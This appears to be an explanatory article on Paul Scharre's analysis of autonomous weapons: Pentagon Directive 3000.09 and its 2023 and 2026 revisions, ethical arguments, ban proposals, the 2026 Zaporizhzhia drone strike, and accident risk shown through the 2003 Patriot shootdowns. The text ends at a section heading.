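# Paul Scharre on autonomous weapons and the US–China contest over AI

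## Who Paul Scharre is and what he counts as an autonomous weapon

Paul Scharre is an American defence analyst who writes about weapons that choose their own targets and about the contest between the United States and China over artificial intelligence. He is executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Earlier, as a Pentagon official, he led the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the US military's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapon systems. Much of the public argument about "killer robots" now uses the directive's definitions.

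Scharre led a special operations reconnaissance team in the Army's 3rd Ranger Battalion, an elite light infantry unit, and served several tours in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to his CNAS staff biography, *Paul Scharre*. He then joined the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Pentagon's central policy staff, where he worked on uncrewed systems, surveillance programmes and directed-energy weapons. He left for CNAS in 2013. He has a degree in physics and a doctorate in war studies from King's College London. His first book, *Army of None* (2018), is about autonomous weapons, and *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) makes his case about AI and the rivalry with China. When he comments on the Pentagon's policy, he is partly assessing his own work, though he points out where later officials have loosened it.

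### What "autonomous" means

Scharre worked out his definitions with Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later ran the Pentagon office that receives requests for review under the directive. In their paper *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015), they call a machine autonomous if it performs some task by itself once somebody has switched it on. That definition covers both a robot vacuum cleaner and the Terminator, so they distinguish three dimensions of autonomy, which people tend to mix up.

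It makes little sense to call a machine autonomous without saying which task it does on its own. A self-driving car steers itself, but the passenger still picks the destination. The risk also depends on the task. A toaster and a land mine both work by a simple switch with nobody supervising, but the land mine is far more dangerous.

Autonomy also depends on the person's role while the machine works. A person is "in the loop" if the machine stops and waits for human input. A person is "on the loop" if the machine carries on by itself while somebody watches and can stop it. People are "out of the loop" if nobody can intervene.

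A machine's sophistication is a separate matter. Engineers may call a mechanical thermostat automatic and a rule-following computer system automated, and some reserve "autonomous" for machines that learn and behave in ways nobody could predict from reading the code. Scharre and Horowitz find no clear boundaries between these categories.

The dimensions vary independently, so a more sophisticated weapon isn't necessarily more autonomous. A missile with excellent image recognition that attacks only the tank its operator chose is semi-autonomous, while a crude missile that searches for tanks on its own is autonomous. Scharre used the same scheme again in *Army of None*.

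The task in a weapon that matters most to Scharre is choosing the specific target. Armed forces have automated many other tasks, including tracking, ranking threats, timing the shot and homing. In the Second World War, German submarines carried a torpedo called the Wren, which ran straight for 400 metres and then steered towards the noise of a propeller. The crew fired it at a ship they had already found, so on Scharre and Horowitz's account the crew chose the target and the torpedo corrected their aim. They therefore define an autonomous weapon as one meant to pick out and attack targets even though "a human has not decided those specific targets are to be engaged". The Pentagon defines it as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

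The longer wording is meant to answer critics, including the physicist Mark Gubrud, who argued that a homing missile also selects a target, since its seeker settles on something after launch. Scharre and Horowitz reply that autonomous weapons would then be some seventy years old and the whole discussion "a lot of fuss for nothing". This reply is weaker than it looks, because they start from the view that autonomous weapons, with a few exceptions, do not exist yet, and reject any definition that covers large numbers of weapons already in service. That approach is sensible for isolating what is new, but it does not show that the older weapons leave people in adequate control, which some of the critics doubt.

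### Four weapons and where they fall

Aegis is the US Navy's system for defending ships against missiles and aircraft. In its automatic modes, the crew sets rules in advance, and the system fires at incoming threats that match them while the crew watches and can halt it. That makes it a supervised autonomous weapon. The crew can also switch it to modes with less autonomy, in which it is a semi-autonomous weapon. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had defensive systems of this general type in service or development. Human Rights Watch has called such systems "precursors" of the weapons it campaigns to ban. Scharre and Horowitz treat them as a limited exception because they fire at objects and have a crew on site who can physically shut them down. But they concede that an operator may be too slow to stop the first wrong shot and able only to prevent the next. Patriot, the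 Army's land-based equivalent, has had accidents of this kind.

The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, searches a wide area for enemy radars and dives on any that fits its criteria. Scharre and Horowitz class it as fully autonomous, mostly because of how long it can search. With a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, it can stay in the air for at least 2.7 hours. The American HARM missile also homes in on radars, and its sensor may be just as advanced, but it flies 90 kilometres at more than 1,200 kilometres an hour and is in the air for about four and a half minutes. A crew that fired a HARM without knowing of a particular radar would almost certainly waste it, while a Harpy crew needs to know only that there may be radars in the area.

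There is little doubt that Harpy meets the 2015 definition of an autonomous weapon, since "any enemy radar in this area" is a class of targets and nobody has chosen a specific one. The objection is that people still decide a lot, and Scharre and Sayler (2016) themselves stress that humans would program and launch even a fully autonomous weapon. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a Just Security analysis from the summer of 2026, says only that Harpy is "arguably" autonomous. Harpy was the only operational loitering munition that Scharre and Horowitz could find in 2015. The Just Security analysis cites Ukrainian intelligence on a newer example, the V2U, a Russian loitering munition in use since February 2025 that can reportedly find and attack targets with no operator involved.

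Brimstone, a British anti-armour missile launched from aircraft, is harder to classify. Its radar seeker can tell armoured vehicles from other objects. The crew can fire it at vehicles they have located and let it lock on in flight, or limit its search to a set area. Later versions can also follow a laser pointed at the target. The missile is semi-autonomous when the crew fires it at a tank column they have identified, even though they may not know which missile will hit which tank. If they fired the same missile into an area where they merely expected to find tanks, it would do what Harpy does, for a much shorter time. Scharre and Horowitz accept this result and say that the classification depends on how a military uses a weapon as well as on its seeker. Critics are uncomfortable with this because tactics can change quickly and outsiders cannot inspect them.

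Reports conflict on whether South Korea's **SGR-A1**, a stationary sentry gun built for the border with North Korea, can fire by itself. According to some, it has a mode in which it can do so under supervision, which would make it a supervised autonomous weapon. According to others, a person must authorise every shot, which would make it semi-autonomous. The difference matters more than usual because the gun targets people. Scharre and Horowitz mention the conflict in a footnote to their statement that supervised systems have so far targeted only objects, which is true only if the SGR-A1 needs a person's approval to fire.

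### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The current version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), establishes a design standard and an approval process. Contrary to a common belief, it does not prohibit any class of weapon or require a human "in the loop", a phrase that does not appear in it.

The standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define the phrase. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon and the setting. The more concrete requirements around the phrase give some idea of its content:

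- Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures.
- The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or go back to the operator for instructions.
- Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status and switch its functions on and off.
- Whoever authorises or operates it must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

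None of this requires anyone to approve each target. A commander who understands how a weapon behaves and uses it against a class of targets in a bounded area could meet the standard without seeing what it hits.

The approval process comes on top of ordinary weapons procurement. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. They check, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgement, that it accounts for risks to people and objects other than the target, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. The weapon needs a second approval before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. This round requires test results, trained operators and a full legal review.

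Four groups of weapons skip this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attack, provided they target equipment and not people;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, with the same limit to equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

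If the Pentagon had proposed the four weapons above as new American systems, the 2023 rules would probably have classified them as follows.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis on a crewed ship | No | Supervised, defensive, fires at missiles and aircraft |
| Harpy | Yes | Seeks out its own targets with nobody supervising |
| Brimstone | No, if crews fire it only at vehicles they have picked out | A mode meant for independent hunting would trigger review |
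| SGR-A1 | Yes, if it can fire without approval | The exemption for supervised weapons does not extend to human targets |

The directive does not cover some technologies, including mines, unarmed drones and cyber weapons. Horowitz, by then the responsible official, told reporters in January 2023 that other policies already governed cyber systems (DefenseScoop, 2023). The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need".

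### What changed in 2023

The revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023). In a clause-by-clause review for CNAS, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Scharre found the core definition and the phrase about human judgement essentially unchanged, but several provisions stricter. The old text limited an attack only in time, while the new one also limits it in area, so in his reading the Pentagon cannot field a weapon that roams without bounds. Substantial changes to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment now require new approval. Procurement officials must also record why a weapon does not need senior review, so that fewer weapons skip that review by default.

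Scharre rated the definition of "specific target group" as the most significant change. The phrase separates semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones, and it now covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not every tank of a given model. Just Security describes a case this leaves open. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive. If the drones find and attack them one by one, it is unclear whether a person has still selected those targets.

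The 2023 text loosened other provisions. Testing must now "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as intended, rather than "ensure" it. Any one of the senior officials can request a waiver, where previously they had to ask together. The largest loosening concerns supervised weapons, which under the 2012 text could skip review only if people were physically with them and could shut them down by hand. The 2023 text drops that condition, so the Navy could put an Aegis on an uncrewed ship without special approval. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz called physical access perhaps the most important reason existing supervised weapons were tolerable. A remote operator depends on a data link that an enemy can jam.

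It is difficult to judge how strict the review is in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised policy an inadequate response to the risks. It cited the Congressional Research Service, which reported in 2019 that it knew of no weapon that had gone through senior review, and noted that a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual systems in January 2023. Under the directive, an offensive fully autonomous weapon needs senior approval or a waiver, and the Pentagon has not announced granting either. Just Security goes further than the text, interpreting the directive to mean that the US military does not currently authorise such weapons.

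### The 2026 rewrite

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. It did not specify which provisions should change. It generally aims to speed up adoption by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires military AI to be reliable and controllable, and testing to be rigorous. These aims could justify either minor edits or deep cuts to the directive.

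Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine combat veteran, expected a cut. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dated 12 June, Gallego (2026) argued that weaker safeguards and hurried reviews would risk friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that 90 days left little time to analyse the danger. His most distinctive objection was that a country hosting American forces might withdraw basing or overflight rights after an accident with an autonomous weapon, which would give an adversary a reason to manipulate a hastily fielded system into causing one. He asked Hegseth six questions, including whether the Pentagon had studied that possibility and whether it had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory, and requested answers by 26 June.

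Any new rules will probably apply to many more weapons than the 2012 directive did. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. An internal memo of 30 November sets a target of starting initial operations by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A search in early December 2026 found no published text of the rewritten directive.

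## Should machines be allowed to choose whom to kill?

Campaigners object to autonomous weapons for different reasons, some of which would hold even if the weapons worked perfectly. Human Rights Watch (2025) co-founded Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 270 non-governmental organisations in 70 countries that wants a new treaty. One of Human Rights Watch's arguments is that a machine cannot understand what a life is worth, so a weapon that picks a person out of sensor data violates that person's dignity by treating them as an object, even if a soldier could lawfully have fired the same shot.

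It also argues that nobody might be held responsible for the deaths. A court would struggle to convict an operator for the unpredictable act of a machine the operator could not understand, and victims would find it hard to sue programmers and manufacturers. Austria, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Guatemala were among the states that raised this problem at the United Nations in 2025. The argument is strongest when a weapon does something its users did not expect. If a commander knowingly sends a crude weapon into a crowded street, criminal law already applies to the commander.

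Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, worries most about scale. Killing thousands of people with rifles requires many shooters, some of whom may refuse. A weapon that needs no operator removes that limit, so a small group could kill as many people as it could afford drones for, and could select its victims by face, age or ethnicity. Russell therefore regards small autonomous weapons as potential weapons of mass destruction, a danger that better accuracy would increase.

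### Arkin's case for the machines

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, starts from how badly people behave in war. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. Fewer than half of the soldiers and Marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, and about a tenth admitted mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. A robot does not panic or want revenge for a dead friend. It also has no need to protect itself, so it can wait for better information when a frightened soldier would shoot.

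Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a software component that checks a robot's decision to fire before it reaches the weapon. It blocks any attack that would break constraints drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Arkin would accept an imperfect machine if it did better than soldiers in the same situation, and he has supported a moratorium until machines can meet that test.

The governor's weakness is that it cannot enforce a rule against shooting civilians if the machine cannot recognise them. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who might be playing, hiding, hurt or burying a bomb. Ray Ramos, a former Army Ranger leader, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but not in close combat on the ground.

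His experience supports Arkin's position as much as his own. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight in the Afghan mountains, his snipers and machine-gunners both reported enemy movement, and intercepted radio traffic seemed to confirm it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit two fellow Rangers. Ramos concedes that software comparing the sensor feeds might have caught the contradiction, and concludes that machines should inform such decisions but not make them. He also told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. Human Rights Watch fears that nobody would be able to say the same about a machine's decision.

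### The girl with the goats

Scharre agrees with Arkin about the law. The laws of war deal mostly with effects on the battlefield, such as harm to civilians, and do not require a person to make each targeting decision. He argues that an uncrewed vessel hunting submarines could comply today, because a large metal object deep underwater would not be a civilian site such as a hospital, though it might be a friendly submarine. Complying would be far harder for a weapon used in a city.

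Scharre's reason for wanting people involved anyway comes from a mission early in the Afghan war, which he described in a 2018 talk at the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York. He was with a Ranger sniper team on a mountaintop near the Pakistani border. At sunrise the men found they were badly hidden. A girl of five or six came out of the nearby village with a couple of goats and walked a long circle around the team. The men heard chirping, which they later realised was her radio, and that she was reporting their position. Taliban fighters arrived soon after she left. The gunfight brought out the whole village, and the team eventually had to leave.

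Afterwards the men discussed what to do if it happened again. They thought they might stop the person and search them for a radio. Nobody suggested shooting the girl. Scharre says shooting her would have been legal, since the laws of war set no minimum age for combatants and she was scouting for the enemy. He says it would still have been wrong, and that a machine programmed to comply with the laws of war "would have killed this little girl".

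That last claim goes too far. The law permits attacks on people who take part in hostilities but does not require them. The International Committee of the Red Cross also argues, in 2009 guidance that some military lawyers dispute, that forces should not kill where there is plainly no need to. An engineer could also give a machine a stricter rule than the law's, such as never firing on a child. Arkin could add that restraint was harder for the Rangers than it would have been for a robot, because their own lives were at risk when the Taliban came.

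A narrower but still serious point remains. Someone would have to anticipate a case like the girl's, and the machine would have to recognise her as a child. The Rangers behaved well without needing a rule for her. But one well-trained team's conduct is little evidence of how often soldiers behave well, and Arkin's survey is a reminder that many do not.

### What the person is for

Scharre turned this intuition into a scheme in *Centaur Warfighting* (2016), an article that takes its title from "centaur" chess, in which a human and a computer play as a team. He argued that people have three roles when a weapon fires:

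- As **operators** they do work without which the weapon could not function, such as finding the target.
- As **moral agents** they judge whether using force is right in the circumstances.
- As **fail-safes** they step in when the weapon malfunctions or the situation changes in a way its designers did not expect.

Automation usually takes over the operator's work first, which can make people seem unnecessary even though they are still needed as moral agents and fail-safes. Scharre proposes giving each task to whichever partner, human or machine, does it better. Chess is a weaker precedent for pairing humans with machines than it used to be, because the programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing. That undermines the case for people as operators more than the case for them as moral agents, since playing chess doesn't involve deciding whether it is right to fight.

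The scheme also stops working where the person cannot take part. Scharre names two such cases in a Harvard International Review interview, *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*. A vehicle's defences against a rocket-propelled grenade must act too quickly for anyone to press a button, and an uncrewed aircraft deep in enemy airspace may lose contact with its controller. The first case is narrow and defensive, but jamming, which can cause the second, is a much broader problem and a main reason for putting target recognition on board weapons in Ukraine.

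Diplomats usually discuss this problem in terms of "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. Scharre and Horowitz tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems: A Primer* (2015). In their view, control is meaningful if three conditions hold. First, people make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to be sure that the attack is lawful. Third, the weapon's design and testing, and its users' training, make control effective in practice.

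They did not want a standard that required someone to watch every shot until impact. Like their definition of an autonomous weapon, the primer's standard spares existing weapons that nobody objects to, as CNAS (2014) had urged. But a crew could also meet it while sending a Harpy to hunt for radars along an empty stretch of coast, which campaigners who want a person to choose each target would call a loophole.

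### The quarrel over "Slaughterbots"

In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from advanced technology, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film made with Russell. In it, swarms of palm-sized drones, each with face recognition and a small explosive charge, murder politicians and students. Scharre criticized the film that December in *Why You Shouldn't Fear "Slaughterbots"*, published in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He accepted that the components existed and that terrorists might well attack people with a few drones, but found the film's mass killings far-fetched. Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied in January 2018 with *Why You Should Fear "Slaughterbots"*.

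Scharre and Russell's side disagreed first about whether anyone would build such drones in bulk. Scharre saw no sign that governments wanted millions of tiny weapons for massacring civilians. Russell's side expected an arms race to produce them, because militaries buy whatever is cheap and effective. Russell's side has been closer to right about quantity, since Ukraine now fields about four million drones a year by Scharre's own figure. But people fly nearly all of those drones, and Ukraine uses them to fight an army.

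Scharre expected governments to defend against such drones with jammers, nets and drones of their own, and noted that even chicken wire would stop machines that small. His critics replied that no dependable defence against a swarm existed and that civilians could not be expected to live behind wire. Both sides can find support in Ukraine, where troops have hung nets over roads near the front, but jamming the control link doesn't work on drones that fly without one.

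Scharre also argued that governments keep most military weapons away from terrorists, who would have only small numbers of homemade drones. Russell and his colleagues pointed to the Kalashnikov rifle, which factories made in the tens of millions and which spread around the world. Scharre thought a treaty banning the weapons would not prevent the attacks in the film, because terrorists could still adapt commercial technology. The film's makers, however, wanted the ban to stop industrial production, just as the chemical weapons treaty has closed factories without ending every chemical attack.

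By 2026 Scharre had moved much closer to Russell's side on this last point. He conceded on CNN's *Calls for Rules on Fully Autonomous Weapons; Live Coverage of Clancy Trial* (2026) on 27 August that nobody could stop the technology from being available. But he said a ban on weapons that target people could mean that someone had to make one by hand in a garage, instead of finding them as widely available as assault rifles. Russell's side had made nearly the same argument against him eight years earlier.

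### What he would ban

Scharre's doubts about a general ban come from the history of arms control. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), he and Megan Lamberth, a colleague at CNAS, asked why some restrictions on weapons had held and others had collapsed. States have to want the restriction, which depends on whether the weapon seems horrible or destabilising enough to outweigh its military value. The restriction also has to be workable, which requires a clear line between what is allowed and what is not, a way to know whether others comply, and a manageable number of countries whose cooperation is essential. Soldiers on both sides can understand a rule of "no gas", but a rule allowing "some gas" would lead to arguments about how much and where.

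A general ban on autonomous weapons does badly on nearly all of these. The weapons are useful when an enemy jams communications, many countries can make them, and people disagree about which weapons are autonomous. Verification may be hardest, because a software update can make a remotely piloted drone autonomous, and no inspector can see the change from outside.

*Army of None* ends with four options for governments: ban fully autonomous weapons, ban only those that target people, agree on "rules of the road" for how autonomous weapons behave, or adopt a general principle about human judgement in war. In *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*, a 2024 article for Foreign Affairs, Scharre again judged a comprehensive ban unlikely to succeed and argued for narrower agreements, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

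In his plainest statement on the question, Scharre told CNN that he thinks countries can come together on "anti-personnel autonomous weapons, banning their use", by which he means weapons that deliberately target people rather than military objects. He cites the ban on anti-personnel landmines as a precedent. He has not called for a ban on other autonomous weapons. The ban he described on air covers only use, so factories could still make the weapons. To keep them scarce, states would also have to ban making and selling them, as the landmine treaty does for mines.

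The narrower line has advantages. Crews can escape a weapon that targets tanks by climbing out, but people have no similar way to escape a weapon that targets people. Armies also have many reasons to attack vehicles and radars automatically but, in Scharre's view, fewer reasons to attack individuals that way. The war in Ukraine makes that less certain, because small drones pursue individual soldiers there every day, and either army would benefit if autonomy let its drones do so despite jamming. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian forces tested drones near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, and that these killed Russian soldiers with no human oversight once someone had switched them to "Terminator mode".

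The landmine precedent has also weakened. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and several European countries have recently left it because of the threat from Russia, as ThePrint noted in its coverage of the UN talks.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported in August that the drone responsible had chosen its own final target. The evidence, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by the independent Russian news site, came from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators:

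- The drones, of a type called Molniya, had cameras but no antennas through which an operator could have steered them.
- The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which gave off radio signals.
- Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside, of a kind that costs a few hundred dollars.
- The computer in the drone that struck was not encrypted, so experts could view its stored terrain images and read code that listed the kinds of object it had been trained to attack.

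An operator apparently sent the drone to the petrol station, where it was to find its own target, something like a propane tank. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that on the way it failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

The evidence that no one was steering the drone is fairly strong. A missing antenna is hard to explain otherwise, and Ukraine had recovered similar wreckage before the attack. But all the evidence comes from one side in the war. Reporters saw and photographed computers in two other drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians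 with fully autonomous targeting.

The description "fully autonomous" is more doubtful. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, wants a ban, but he told Jacobin for *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026) that he could not see full autonomy in this case. People had decided that the drone would attack gas cylinders and which petrol station to point it at. He thought Harpy had done much the same for years, and that the new elements were the Russian user, the cheap commercial chip and the dead civilians.

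Scharre's definitions allow that reading. Sending a drone to a petrol station with several propane tanks is much like firing Brimstone at a tank column that the crew has identified, which he and Horowitz count as semi-autonomous. But on CNN, Scharre used a Russian attack on a petrol station as an example of drones that find and attack targets without anyone "approving those specific targets". The classification depends on whether the target was the station or the propane tank, and the definition does not specify how finely to divide a target.

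The strike is a difficult case for each position. The accountability gap is small here, because existing ideas of responsibility are enough to ask who chose to attack a petrol station, which is normally a civilian object. The drone had apparently learned to recognise fuel tanks but had no evident means of detecting people on the ground, so it fell far short of Arkin's law-abiding robot. The ban that Scharre favours would not have covered it, because it was targeting an object rather than people. The immediate cause of the deaths was a collision with a wall, which can happen to any kind of drone, although a pilot watching the camera might have steered around the building or called off the attack.

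### Definitions and diplomacy in 2026

Scharre complained in CNAS's *Before Anyone Bans Killer Robots, We Have to Define What They Are* (2015) that campaigners wanted to ban killer robots when "nobody is sure what that is". Eleven years later, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University who also advised the Pentagon, make a similar complaint in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*. People use the same few terms for anything from a cruise missile that can fly without GPS to a machine that decides whom to kill, and the confusion contributed to this year's dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. Horowitz and Kahn would ask how autonomous a weapon is instead of whether it is autonomous. The degree of autonomy depends on both the technology and how people choose to use it.

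They also distinguish weapons from software that recommends targets to commanders. People still decide whether to act on those recommendations, so on this view the software is not a weapon system, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover it. Critics of AI targeting in Gaza would consider that a large omission.

A spectrum describes the technology better than a yes-or-no test does, but it makes a treaty harder to write because a ban has to start at some point on the spectrum. This is another argument for a rule about targeting people. Such a rule depends on what a weapon attacks, so negotiators could agree on it without first settling how much autonomy is too much. Compliance would be no easier to check, though. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read the drone's list of targets only because nobody had encrypted it.

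Campaigners and Scharre disagree less on substance than one might expect from the slogans. Stop Killer Robots wants to ban systems that target people and systems that people cannot properly control, and to require meaningful human control over all other weapons. The Red Cross has recommended a similar combination since 2021. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether to seek a binding treaty that the main military powers may refuse to join.

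Those powers have preferred looser commitments or none. The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. It calls on them to test their systems, train users and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways, but it isn't legally binding and doesn't ban any weapons. Even voluntary statements have since become harder to agree on. At a 2026 summit on military AI in Spain, the United States, China, Russia and Israel all declined to sign the summit declaration, according to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by CIGI, a Canadian think tank on international governance.

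The main UN talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that in March 2026 the United States and Russia were among the states opposing new binding rules, on the grounds that existing law is enough. The draft under discussion called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", which combines the Pentagon's preferred word, "judgment", with the campaigners' word, "control". The chair, Robert in den Bosch, already expected states to miss the UN secretary-general's 2026 deadline for a treaty.

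The expert group finished three years of work in the early hours of 5 September. A record number of states now supported negotiating binding rules, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the group's final report "significantly watered down". The group agreed on how to characterise autonomous weapons, but not on a definition. It left the next step to the convention's review conference in November, which could open negotiations if no member objected.

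Stop Killer Robots has urged states to work through the UN General Assembly as well, where a majority is enough. That would get around a Russian or American veto, but could produce a treaty that neither country signs. Scharre told the Harvard International Review that the most effective agreement is whichever one states keep, and that a document the leading military powers ignore would not help. Supporters of the landmine ban can fairly reply that the ban made landmines disreputable well beyond the countries that joined.

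## Could automated weapons start or widen a war by accident?

A weapon can comply with the laws of war and still fire when nobody wanted a fight. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for CNAS, Scharre sets law and ethics aside, assumes armed forces will find some lawful uses for autonomous weapons, and asks how much harm one could do if it failed. He argues that such weapons will sometimes fail, however carefully engineers build them. In later work he adds that the automated forces of two rival states could react to each other and start a war neither government chose.

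### Why one fault could do so much damage

Scharre uses "operational risk" to mean both the chance that people lose control of a weapon and the consequences if they do. He uses "damage potential" to mean the harm a failing weapon could do before people regain control. That depends on its firepower, range and rate of fire, and on how long people take to notice the fault and stop it. The number of identical weapons matters too, because they all run the same software and might all make the same mistake at once. Soldiers make mistakes all the time, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same one simultaneously.

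Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 air-defence batteries share a fault that makes them treat friendly aircraft as hostile. Each fires one missile at a wrong target every two minutes, and commanders need ten minutes to shut them all down. That makes 20 × 0.5 × 10 = 100 wrong shots. Stopping the batteries after two minutes would cut the total to 20. If each battery carried only four missiles, the total could not exceed 80. This is a worst case, since it assumes the fault strikes every battery at once and an aircraft is always in range.

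*Army of None*, as retold by AI and Faith, describes a real case from finance. A faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital moved $2.6 million a second, about $7 billion in all, for 45 minutes before engineers could halt it. The firm lost a net $460 million, more than the $365 million it had in assets that morning.

The risk also depends on how many targets a weapon can hit and how commanders use it. A Harpy that mistakes a civilian radar for an enemy one destroys only that radar and itself, while a reusable autonomous drone with several missiles could hit several wrong targets. Launching a Harpy is a decision to attack, but a commander might send the reusable drone on patrol during a crisis, and it could fire on a genuine enemy radar before any government had decided to fight.

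Scharre doubts that testing can remove these failures. He relies on "normal accident" theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow illustrated with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In a complex system, small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and if the parts are tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before operators understand it. At Three Mile Island, a leaky seal led to the loss of two cooling pumps, and a repair tag hid the light showing that an emergency valve was closed. The operators took eight minutes to find that valve, and two hours and twenty minutes to find another that had stuck open.

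Scharre cites a rate of 0.1 to 0.5 errors per thousand lines of code for software that has been rigorously tested. At that rate, the F-35 fighter, which has more than 20 million lines, would contain at least 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though most would presumably be harmless. Perrow's theory supports the claim that autonomous weapons will eventually fail, but it doesn't give a rate of serious accidents, so a commander can't use it to judge whether the weapons would fail more often than soldiers do.

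Machine learning adds errors that no person would make. In one experiment Scharre cites, an image classifier was more than 99.6 per cent confident that patterns resembling static were animals or other objects. Machines can also have strengths unlike a person's. In the 2020 AlphaDogfight trials, run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, a program from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. It relied heavily on head-on gun shots, which human pilots avoid because they risk a collision and allow almost no time to aim. But the simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position, which no real cockpit provides.

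### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 24 March, one battery's computer classified a British Tornado as a radar-homing missile. The system that identifies friendly aircraft also failed, a problem already known from exercises. The battery was in a semi-autonomous mode, so its operator could have refused to fire, but he accepted the computer's classification, and the Tornado's crew were killed.

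Commanders then put the batteries on standby to prevent automatic firing. On 2 April one battery showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the system to "ready", either unaware that it was in automatic mode or forgetting what that meant. The battery fired, and its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Investigators could not explain why the missile homed in on that aircraft.

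These were two of only 11 Patriot engagements in the war, or 18 per cent. But the error rate was tiny relative to the opportunities for error. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties and 60 batteries were deployed, so the batteries had millions of chances to mistake a friend for an enemy.

Scharre concludes that people limited the damage, because the crews could stop after each mistake, whereas a fully autonomous Patriot might have kept shooting. That is plausible, at least for the first kind of error. A day after the Tornado's loss, another Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the radar. But nobody fielded a fully autonomous Patriot for comparison, and the accidents are also evidence against relying on people as fail-safes. In the first, the person in the loop approved the error, and in the second the operator did not realise that he was giving an order to fire.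 Army researchers blamed "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation", and requiring more approvals would not correct that.

### From accident to flash war

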